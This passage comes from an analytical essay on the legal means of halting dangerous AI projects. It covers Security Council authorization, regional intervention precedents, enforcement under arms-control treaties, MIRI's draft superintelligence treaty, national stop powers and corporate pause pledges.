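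Hathaway and colleagues, following the lawyer Peter Harrell, argue that "enforcement action" in Article 53 means force that would be illegal without the Council's approval. The article would therefore not apply to force used under a valid treaty clause, which would be legal anyway. They propose that the organization report to the Council and explain its use of force, as states acting in self-defence must.

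Amvane takes a middle position. He regards intervention under Article 4(h) as enforcement because the state has not requested it, so in principle the AU must ask the Council first. But he thinks the AU may go ahead if the Council is deadlocked while people are dying, though not if the Council expressly refuses. A veto usually produces no decision, so the AU's right to act would largely depend on whether a failed vote counts as refusal or as silence. In a common position on UN reform, AU members accepted that regional intervention needs the Council's approval, but added that in urgent cases approval could come "after the fact", as it had in Liberia.

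The dispute concerns military force. When the Organization of American States imposed economic measures on the Dominican Republic in 1960, the Soviet Union argued that the measures needed the Security Council's approval, and lost. In 1997 ECOWAS embargoed Sierra Leone on its own authority, then asked the Council to make the embargo universal, and the Council did. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise cut off a violator's chip supply at once and then ask the Council to bind all other states. A worldwide treaty would arguably not be a "regional arrangement" under Article 53, though Article 2(4) would still apply to any use of force.

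### Cyprus and vague consent

When Cyprus became independent in 1960, it signed a Treaty of Guarantee with Britain, Greece and Turkey. If someone breached the treaty, the three guarantors were to consult. If they could not act together, each could take action alone with "the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created. The treaty does not specify whether "action" includes force.

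On 15 July 1974 officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew President Makarios, hoping to unite Cyprus with Greece. Turkey consulted Britain, which declined to join, and landed troops on 20 July. The coup government fell three days later. In August Turkish forces nevertheless attacked again and took more than a third of the island, where they remain. Even if the treaty permitted the first landing, a lasting partition did not restore the state of affairs of 1960. *International Law and Diplomacy on the Cyprus Question* sets out further arguments against such treaty rights, including duress and the unequal position of the parties.

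The treaty's main defect was that it let one interested guarantor judge both the breach and the remedy, which wrote the unilateralist's curse into law. Its vagueness made this worse. A similar dispute arose in 2025, when the law professors John Yoo and Robert Delahunty argued that the treaty on the neutrality of the Panama Canal entitles the United States to intervene in Panama. Just Security's *Ambiguity Is Not Authorization* rejects this as a misinterpretation. Any AI treaty meant to permit force would have to authorize it explicitly and specify who decides.

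### Gambia and Niger

In 1999, ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States, adopted a protocol that permits intervention on much wider grounds than Article 4(h) does. These grounds include a looming humanitarian disaster, the overthrow of an elected government, and any other situation its Mediation and Security Council chooses. Hathaway and colleagues call this wording dangerously broad. They also calculate that four states could approve an intervention, because the council needs six of its nine members for a quorum and decides by two-thirds of those present.

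The protocol's best-known success came in Gambia. In December 2016 President Yahya Jammeh lost an election and refused to leave office. ECOWAS threatened to remove him. On 19 January 2017 the winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and asked for help. The UN Security Council backed ECOWAS's efforts the same day, but it stressed political means and did not authorize force. Troops led by Senegal crossed the border, and Jammeh went into exile two days later. Because Barrow had invited the troops, the case does not settle whether the protocol alone would have been enough.

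In Niger, by contrast, ECOWAS threatened force but never sent troops. Soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023, and four days later ECOWAS gave them a week to reinstate him or face measures that might include force. It ordered its standby force to prepare in August, after the deadline had passed. Mali and Burkina Faso had declared that they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves, and Nigeria's Senate had urged its president to find a peaceful way out. Niger's generals also controlled a much larger country than Jammeh had and had allies willing to fight, while Jammeh had led a small army in a country almost surrounded by Senegal. The legal text was the same in both cases, so it can hardly explain the different results.

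In January 2024 Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately. The bloc cited its one-year notice period, and the three countries formally left in January 2025.

### States that never signed

Once a state has left the protocol, the protocol no longer counts as its consent to intervention. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's agreement. Article 4(h) did not apply to Morocco, which had left the OAU in the 1980s, until it joined the AU in 2017, even though nearly every other African government had accepted the clause.

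This is the main limit on consent as a basis for stopping AI projects. MIRI's draft treaty claims some authority over non-parties, but that authority cannot come from consent.

Among treaty members, consent could still allow inspectors, or as a last resort soldiers, to enter a state where a company has hidden a data centre or a later government has violated the treaty. Members can also agree to stop their own firms from selling chips, chipmaking machines or cloud services to outsiders. They do not need the outsiders' permission to do this, though trade agreements may restrict it. If all the countries that make the most advanced chips joined, an outsider would have trouble equipping a large project.

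If the government that owns the mountain site never signed the treaty, the signatories could therefore try to cut off the project's supply of hardware. If the project already has the chips, the signatories would need a legal ground other than the treaty to enter and seize them, either self-defence or a Security Council vote.

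## Writing an enforcement clause into an AI treaty

Drafters of an AI treaty could draw on the enforcement clauses in existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. None of those clauses authorizes force, and each eventually leads to the Security Council, where the treaty's members lose control of the case.

### How existing treaties refer a violation

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no compliance procedure of its own. It relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not turning civilian material into bombs. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who forwards the report to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The Board "shall" call on the state to remedy it and "shall" report the case to the Security Council and the General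 Assembly.

On paper, reporting a state for non-compliance is almost automatic, but the IAEA's governors have made it a choice. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, counts six states that the Board had reported by 2022, and finds that governments have never agreed on what "non-compliance" means. Under the agency's standard inspection agreement, the Board does not have to prove that a bomb program exists. It may report a state if inspectors cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons.

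*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) explains why the IAEA Board still hesitates to report states to the Security Council. Reporting a fellow member is a dramatic step, the governors like to decide by consensus, and they may prefer to keep a case within the agency rather than risk a veto in the Council. The Board has penalties of its own, such as cutting off technical aid, but it has tended not to use them in case the state withdraws. The procedure went most smoothly in 1992, when Romania's new government reported its predecessor for secretly separating 100 milligrams of plutonium, and the Board forwarded the case to the Council for information only.

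The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members more steps to take before they turn to the United Nations. Under Article XII, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, the convention's Executive Council first asks a state to correct a compliance problem by a deadline. If the state fails to do so, the Conference, where every member has a vote, may suspend some of the state's rights under the convention. If the violation could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures such as trade restrictions. In especially grave cases, it must bring the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

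Syria has been through most of the Chemical Weapons Convention's enforcement process. Investigators concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council set a deadline, which Syria missed. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to take away Syria's vote and its right to hold office in the organization. The UN Security Council had earlier come close to an advance authorization. In Resolution 2118, in September 2013, it decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not give up its chemical weapons. But it left the measures to a later vote, and when members proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them.

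The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Under its Article VI, a member that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council, and all members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. No member used the article until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological programs in Ukraine. Russia's proposal for an investigation got two votes, its own and China's. Three permanent members voted against it and ten elected members abstained. Few governments believed the accusation, so the outcome may well have been right, but the accused state had a veto and could have used it against a much stronger accusation.

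### What referral achieved

North Korea's case reached the Council quickly. Inspectors first visited in May 1992 and soon found that the country's plutonium did not match its declarations. On 1 April 1993 the Board found it in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with four abstentions, and the Council had the report within a week. China opposed a firm demand, so in May the Council only "called upon" North Korea to comply. The Board reported the country again in June 1994, and this time North Korea left the agency. The United States, negotiating on its own, obtained a freeze on plutonium production later that year. The freeze collapsed in 2002, and the Council did not agree on a response to a further referral in 2003. It imposed its first sanctions in October 2006, thirteen and a half years after the first referral, when North Korea had already tested a bomb.

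Iran's case took longer to reach the Security Council. An opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in August 2002, but the Board put off a finding while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Tehran. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and reported it to the Council in February 2006. Sanctions began that December and grew heavier until 2010, but Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges for enriching uranium in 2006 to about 19,000 by late 2013, when it accepted interim limits. The final agreement of July 2015 cut that number to about 6,000 in return for relief from sanctions.

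The referral probably contributed to that agreement. The Council's sanctions bound every state and gave the United States and Europe a common basis for their own, harsher measures against Iranian oil and banks. But the agreement came more than nine years after the referral, and six governments negotiated it outside the Board and the Council.

In Syria's nuclear case, Israel acted before any international ruling, bombing a building at Dair Alzour in September 2007. Syria razed the ruins before inspectors arrived the following June, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not conclude until May 2011 that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor". The IAEA Board then voted to report Syria to the UN Security Council by only 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia argued that the site no longer existed and so threatened nobody, and the Council took no action. A government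 that bombed a data centre and asked for a ruling afterwards could expect the same result.

The pattern has continued. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The Board did not report that finding to the Council until September 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, so Murphy expects no concrete action from the Council.

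An AI treaty that copied these clauses would have the same delays. A new program needs years to enrich uranium for a bomb, and the Council was still late. The Council would have far less time to stop a training run.

### A council of two

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI went well beyond referral in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, released in November 2025. Their draft treaty bans large training runs, moves AI chips into monitored sites, and restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. It puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as the only initial members. The council makes policy by consensus, approves inspections of suspected sites, and appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates the monitoring. Either member can veto the technical body's decisions.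 Other governments may join the treaty, and the council may invite some of them into its discussions, but they have no vote unless the council adds them as members.

Scher and colleagues say this reflects who leads in AI, and argue that a small council can adapt quickly. Under Article XIV, the council can amend the treaty for every party, and an amendment takes effect as soon as the council's members agree. Brazil could sign a treaty with a narrow enforcement clause, and the United States and China could widen that clause a year later.

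The rules that trigger enforcement can change faster still. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training runs, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A power like this seems necessary, because a single discovery could make a previously harmless amount of computing dangerous. But the article sets no grace period for work already under way, so a legal training run could become a violation before it finishes. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build ASI, so the Director-General's emergency decision could turn a company's ordinary project into grounds for an attack.

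Article XI sets out the procedure for disputes. A government that suspects another of a violation raises its concern with that government and informs the Director-General and the council. The suspected government has five days to explain itself. If the complaining government is not satisfied, it can ask the council to examine the matter and order an inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force under Article XII.

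This would work tolerably well against a third country that both council members distrusted, but it fails when one of them is the suspect. If China believed the United States had hidden a cluster in Nevada and asked for an inspection, the United States could block it by refusing consent in the council. The draft models its inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it.

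Scher and colleagues do give the two powers other ways to watch each other. Each runs its own verification effort and receives everything the technical body learns. According to MIRI's *Summary*, American and Chinese inspectors on site must also both approve any training run big enough to need monitoring. This approval covers only declared facilities, but each country's verification effort draws on its intelligence services and could well find a hidden one. Even then, the council cannot rule against either of its founders, so each could enforce the treaty against the other only by acting alone.

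### Protective Actions

Article XII authorizes what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotaging a project through its computers, seizing its chips, and destroying its hardware by military force. A party may take such action if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to develop or deploy ASI in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate, and a last resort. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans, and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first.

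The article also limits what the attacker may do. The attacker must minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical", and it may not use the operation to change a government, take resources or annex territory. When it acts, or as soon as security allows, it must publicly state its purpose and targets and commit to stopping under stated conditions. The operation must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, once the chips are verifiably destroyed or surrendered, or once the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed. Other parties agree not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression. Afterwards, the Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly aimed.

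Suppose the government behind the mountain site has joined the treaty. A neighbour with good satellites and long-range missiles concludes that the weather centre is training ASI. The training run may finish in three weeks, so the neighbour has no time for sanctions. It bombs the building that night and publishes its statement in the morning, giving the coordinates, the purpose of the strike and a promise to stop if inspectors are allowed in. By its own account, it has complied with all of Article XII.

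### Where the clause is weak

Article XII lets "a State Party" act alone, before the council has found a violation or even heard the suspect's explanation. The state must try milder measures first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and almost any advanced training run would qualify as one. This brings back the unilateralist's curse, because the government with the lowest standard for "credible evidence" could start a war on behalf of the rest. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee gave Turkey much the same freedom in Cyprus, in vaguer words.

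Scher and colleagues are aware of this. They set short deadlines for disputes in the hope that governments will wait for a ruling, and add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. That is true, but a treaty does not have to declare such action lawful in advance. It could excuse a government that acted alone only if there had been no time for a ruling, and require the government to prove that afterward. The draft requires a much weaker justification.

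The legal foundation is also doubtful. Article XII invokes the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that the speed and scale of the danger may require acting pre-emptively, but this assertion does not make a training run an armed attack. The draft offers several precedents, but they mostly show that states have taken such actions, not that the actions were lawful. The Security Council imposed the sanctions on Iran, and it does not need a right of self-defence to impose sanctions. No government has acknowledged carrying out the Stuxnet sabotage. Britain and the United States defended their 1998 bombing of Iraq by citing earlier Council resolutions. The June 2025 strikes on Iran are a closer precedent because the United States claimed self-defence, but many states disputed that claim.

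By contrast, when Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, with the United States voting in favour.

The weakness may not matter much among the treaty's members, because the article could rest on their advance consent instead, though the doubts about such consent would still apply. It matters more for non-members, because Article XII also applies to them and they have not consented to it. The members cannot expand their right of self-defence against other states by agreement among themselves. Their shared reading of Article 51 would be some evidence of what the Charter now means if nearly every country joined, but very little if only two countries and a few allies did.

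Ending an operation could be as hard as justifying it. A Protective Action would end most cleanly if the coalition certified that the work had stopped, which requires inspectors on the ground. Iran has not let the IAEA back into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed, Murphy reports, and the agency does not know how much of Iran's highly enriched uranium survived. A government whose data centre has just been destroyed may also refuse to admit inspectors. The attacker would then decide for itself when the danger was over. If it sat on the Executive Council, it could presumably also veto any certificate it disliked from the technical body.

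The United States and China are among the countries best able to destroy a defended data centre abroad, and both sit on the council that would review the attack afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, either could block a ruling against itself. If a smaller state acted rashly, the council could order the measures it uses against AI violators, such as extra monitoring or sanctions. The article does not provide for compensation, so if the target really was a weather centre, its owners would get at most a finding in their favour.

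A variant of the clause, Article XII on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires the council to report its review to a Conference of the Parties. The two powers would at least have to explain themselves to the other members, though those members still wouldn't have a vote on the verdict.

### The case for open terms

Scher and colleagues concede that they could have left out any mention of force, as similar agreements usually do, and let everyone draw their own conclusions. They chose to be explicit because they regard deterrence as central to the treaty and think it works better when a government knows what will happen if it cheats. Explicit terms also let them include restrictions that an unspoken threat would lack. They are worried about a leader who mistakenly sees recklessly built superintelligence as a prize. Such a leader might not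 be deterred by the technology's danger, but could still be deterred by the prospect of losing the data centre.

MIRI's *Summary* puts more weight on the peaceful parts. It describes the draft as an attempt to avert military conflict. It argues that frightened states may attack anyway and need verification, a way to settle disputes and an orderly exit as alternatives to attacking.

Much of this argument is sound. Nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty required Israel or the United States to publish a list of targets or the conditions on which they would stop bombing Iran. If states are going to use force anyway, a rule against occupation and a duty to explain are improvements. Deterrence is also a good reason to write the consequences down, but not to let each member decide on them alone. A government planning to cheat would have at least as much to fear from a clause that let a trusted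 body authorize a strike within two days. The limits on force have a related problem, because a ban on disproportionate force restrains an attacker only if someone else judges what was disproportionate, and the draft gives no one that role for the two strongest members.

### Leaving the treaty

North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb, and Scher and colleagues wrote Article XV with that in mind. A member may leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, which is the usual wording in arms control treaties. During those twelve months, it must move its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to a place abroad that the council approves, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for this requirement. A state that has left can still face Protective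 Actions if it starts work on ASI.

They cite the sanctions on North Korea after 2006 to support that continued exposure. The comparison does not quite hold, because those sanctions came from the Security Council, whose powers apply to every UN member whatever treaties it has left. A better argument is that, under the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends a state's obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise, so a treaty can make some duties outlast membership. Article XV could state that a member's consent to enforcement survives its withdrawal, and the departing government would at least have agreed to that once. Instead, the draft treats a former member like any other non-member and relies on self-defence.

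*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), presented at a workshop in July 2026, takes the opposite approach to exit. It describes a hypothetical cap on training signed by China and the members of NATO. The agreement lasts five years, during which a new organization works out the conditions under which the limits could safely rise. If the signatories cannot agree on those conditions, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a signatory can also leave early on only four months' notice.

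Finke's four-month withdrawal period is meant for a case in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a frontier training run and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members need to be free of the agreement by the time the outsider is ready. MIRI's draft would subject the same country to export controls and, if those fail, to Protective Actions. The two designs differ mainly over whether a coalition can stop outsiders. If it can, a quick exit is an unnecessary risk, and Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. If it cannot, members who have shipped their chips abroad will have left themselves without the means to respond.

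A short exit has a cost, though. A government that means to give notice first and build afterwards has to wait only four months.

### Enforcement without force

Finke's agreement contains no clause authorizing force. Finke assumes that a violation would lead to sanctions or a complaint to the Security Council, as under most treaties, and that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke calls this the pessimistic case and admits that the material constraints on those powers would be minor. Reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with others. The government such a treaty most needs to restrain is one that believes ASI would make it rich and invulnerable, and that government might not expect to need other states' goodwill for long.

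In the more hopeful case Finke describes, members would build enforcement into the hardware. They would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt a violator's work by withholding them. Scher and colleagues mention several versions in their notes but left them out of the draft itself. American and Chinese officials could install shutoff switches in each other's large clusters. Chips could carry locks that stop them from working without regular approval from several countries. Or governments could put their most important clusters in third countries, which could seize them if the owner broke the agreement.

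Such a lock is a form of consent that a later government cannot easily withdraw. Lawyers dispute whether a state may revoke its promise to admit foreign troops, but a chip that needs a foreign signature stops working without one. Shutting down chips kills nobody and, unlike bombing a building, can be reversed if the accusation turns out to be false. The drawbacks are that the locks need more development, a member could use its key to extort the others, and chips made outside the system or stripped of their locks would be unaffected. The locks would be most useful between the United States and China, where Article XI is least effective.

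### Whether states would sign

A country has an obvious reason not to join a treaty that lets other states bomb its data centres. Finke makes a milder point about sovereignty in general. Governments expect their view of AI to change quickly, so they prefer agreements that leave them a way out, and they are more likely to violate an agreement that takes too much control from them. Finke adds that states will give up more control when they are more afraid. They accepted international nuclear inspections, which had no precedent, because they had come to believe that nuclear war could destroy them.

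Air strikes, however, are much harder to accept than inspections. To ratify MIRI's draft, two-thirds of the US Senate would have to agree that China may destroy a data centre in Virginia on credible evidence, and that America will not retaliate. China's leaders would have to accept the same for a data centre in Guizhou. It is hard to imagine either country agreeing unless it was convinced that ASI would kill its own citizens, and if both were convinced of that, neither would have much reason to cheat.

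Nearly every African state accepted Article 4(h), which lets the African Union intervene in its member states. But they reserved the decision to an assembly in which each of them had a vote, and they had good reason to think it would seldom vote to intervene. MIRI's draft gives smaller states neither a vote on enforcement nor good reason to expect that it would be rare, so the African Union's example does not show that governments would sign it.

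A defender of the clause could answer that staying out brings no safety, because Article XII also covers outsiders and the treaty denies them advanced chips. Access to chips is a real reason to join, but the threat of force is a weaker one and may even discourage joining. A member gives up its right to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, while an outsider faces the same threat and keeps all its legal objections. A government that worries about being a target and doesn't need many chips could be better off staying out.

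Scher and colleagues write that the political will to sign such a treaty does not exist yet. They sketch a sequence that begins with joint declarations and hotlines between Washington and Beijing, moves on to shared information and tested verification, and reaches the full treaty only at the fourth stage. The clause authorizing force could come even later. The IAEA strengthened its inspections in the 1990s through an Additional Protocol that states could accept separately, and most eventually did. An AI treaty could likewise begin with inspections, chip controls and sanctions, and put the authority to use force in a separate protocol. States willing to accept that protocol could bind one another without driving others away from the treaty, though the governments it would be most important to bind would probably join last.

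Even a clause that fully authorized force would be the wrong way to handle most violations. Articles I and IX of the draft require each member to prevent forbidden work on its own territory and to give a domestic agency the power to punish it. If a company in Texas or Shenzhen exceeded the limits, its own government would be expected to shut the project down. Foreign missile strikes would become an option only if that government could not or would not act.

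## Putting stop powers into national law and company policy

Shutting down a company in Texas or Shenzhen would be an ordinary act of domestic government. Officials need a domestic law to cut the power to a data centre in their own country, but they do not need a vote of the Security Council. They can also learn the facts more easily, because a regulator can demand records, question staff and inspect the building, while a foreign government may have little more than satellite pictures.

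A treaty like MIRI's draft would depend on national stop powers, because a government can keep a promise to police its companies only if its law allows it to act. In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass a law before any agency could enforce a promise to halt private companies. Other states also have a better excuse to intervene if a country's law doesn't let it stop its own companies. Domestic stop powers don't help with the mountain site, where the government itself is the suspect.

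### What regulators can already stop

The clearest existing power belongs to the European Commission. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

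The Commission can first evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can then open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider may offer safety measures that the Commission makes binding. It can demand such measures on grounds of systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models) only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission therefore has wide discretion, and companies have little idea when it would order a withdrawal.

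The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could not use Article 93 to stop a first training run. A company that kept its most capable model for its own researchers could probably avoid Article 93 too. A recall would achieve little once people had downloaded and copied a model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend a service, but likewise do not cover models the company has not offered to the public.

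American states have gone less far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The largest of them must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within fifteen days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but no official can halt a training run or a release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and would have let the attorney general seek court orders against dangerous ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

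The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and the prohibition, the act's strongest provision, was dropped. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the New York and California laws and Illinois's SB 315, which passed in 2026, as transparency legislation. Such laws could give a government early warning of a dangerous project, but the government would need some other power to stop it.

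### Proposals in Washington

In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would supply part of that power. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design against catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In return, states would lose the right to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

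The negotiators had published no text. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Maria Cantwell, a senior Democrat, wanted the national laboratories to run them. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that there was still no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

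Other bills fared no better. Senator Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board that would have 45 days of access to a model before its release. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had blocked the bill. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a much more drastic bill, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders, that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry.

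Washington did produce a voluntary accord, signed at the White House on 29 September, in which the leading companies agreed to police themselves. In early December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found that there were still no new laws and "no real enforcement". Two weeks before the signing, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had warned senators that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow.

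Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic signed the accord, has proposed progressively stronger powers. Earlier in 2026 he wanted a regulator modelled on the US aviation authority that could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His plan combined outside evaluators working inside the companies, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China.

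*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, gives the most detailed version, outlining principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could follow a defined procedure to block training and internal use as well as release. This would close the gap in Article 93 and the Senate draft. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

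The waiting period is more like a trigger than the blocking power is, because it would apply automatically to any significantly more capable model, without an official first having to find the model dangerous. Its effect may be modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it applied to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland supports the blocking power but expects officials and companies to dispute each use of it, since nobody can yet measure these risks well. He would prefer a cap on the computing power companies devote to AI research, which is easier to check.

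### The objections

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of many small, specialized models cannot. His argument has force against a licensing system for every model, but less against the scheme in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Most start-ups fall far below those thresholds. The exemption has a drawback, however, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen note.

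Sacks had raised a different objection in September, writing that if the leading companies feared superintelligence, they could agree not to build it, and would need neither an antitrust waiver nor an approval process that displaced product liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks thought liability and market pressure already disciplined them. Amodei's November essay keeps liability alongside regulation, so a company that obeyed the rules could still be sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but insufficient. A lawsuit can compensate people for an ordinary accident, but it is a poor deterrent against a catastrophe that would leave the company unable to pay or leave nobody to sue it.

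In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that the company calling for a slower race is currently winning it. Distrust of that company's motives is one reason to keep the state laws in place and a reason against letting companies write the terms of a government stop power, though it doesn't settle whether the government should have that power. Anthropic would accept federal limits on the state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposal, and Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards.

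Lifland doubts that domestic law can do enough on its own. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. But a domestic start may still be useful. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy and weaker methods to steal.

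### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to pause training or delay release on its own if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required, and Anthropic would wait until it had met those requirements before continuing. This worked much like an advance authorization that applied to the company itself. The board could amend the policy without a regulator's consent, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission.

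Anthropic used that freedom in May 2025, about a week before it first released a model under its stricter security standard, when it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, and said it would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

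Anthropic gave several reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. It doubted that any company could meet the highest security requirements without government help, and governments had not acted. It also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This last argument applies the unilateralist's curse to building AI, and it is hard to fault as an account of what one company can achieve by pausing.

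Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had read a draft and thought Anthropic's change understandable, but he took it as evidence that methods for assessing and controlling the risks were not keeping up. He warned that without a fixed point at which the company must stop, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. Competition was also a foreseeable difficulty. A pledge to pause is easy to keep when no competitor is close behind, so Anthropic's pledge most needed to withstand the competitive pressure that led the company to withdraw it.

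Like Anthropic, OpenAI left itself room to depart from its safety commitments. In April 2025 it reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California law requires a large developer to follow its published framework but allows it to change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days. The attorney general can therefore punish a company for violating its framework, but the company can avoid this by changing the framework first.

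*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports new voluntary steps from Amodei's November essay. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will experiment with waiting fourteen days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps put Anthropic at a real disadvantage in a close race, though Lifland estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The trigger for stopping altogether is now the company's own belief, which no outsider can test. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

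A trigger is therefore only as firm as the rule for changing it. That rule should allow revision, since thresholds written in 2023 may measure the wrong thing by 2026, and Anthropic had some reason to revise its own. A sound rule would let a company tighten its trigger at once but require advance notice and an outside body's consent before loosening it. The notice period would have to be longer than a training run, or a company could loosen its trigger and finish the model before anyone objected.

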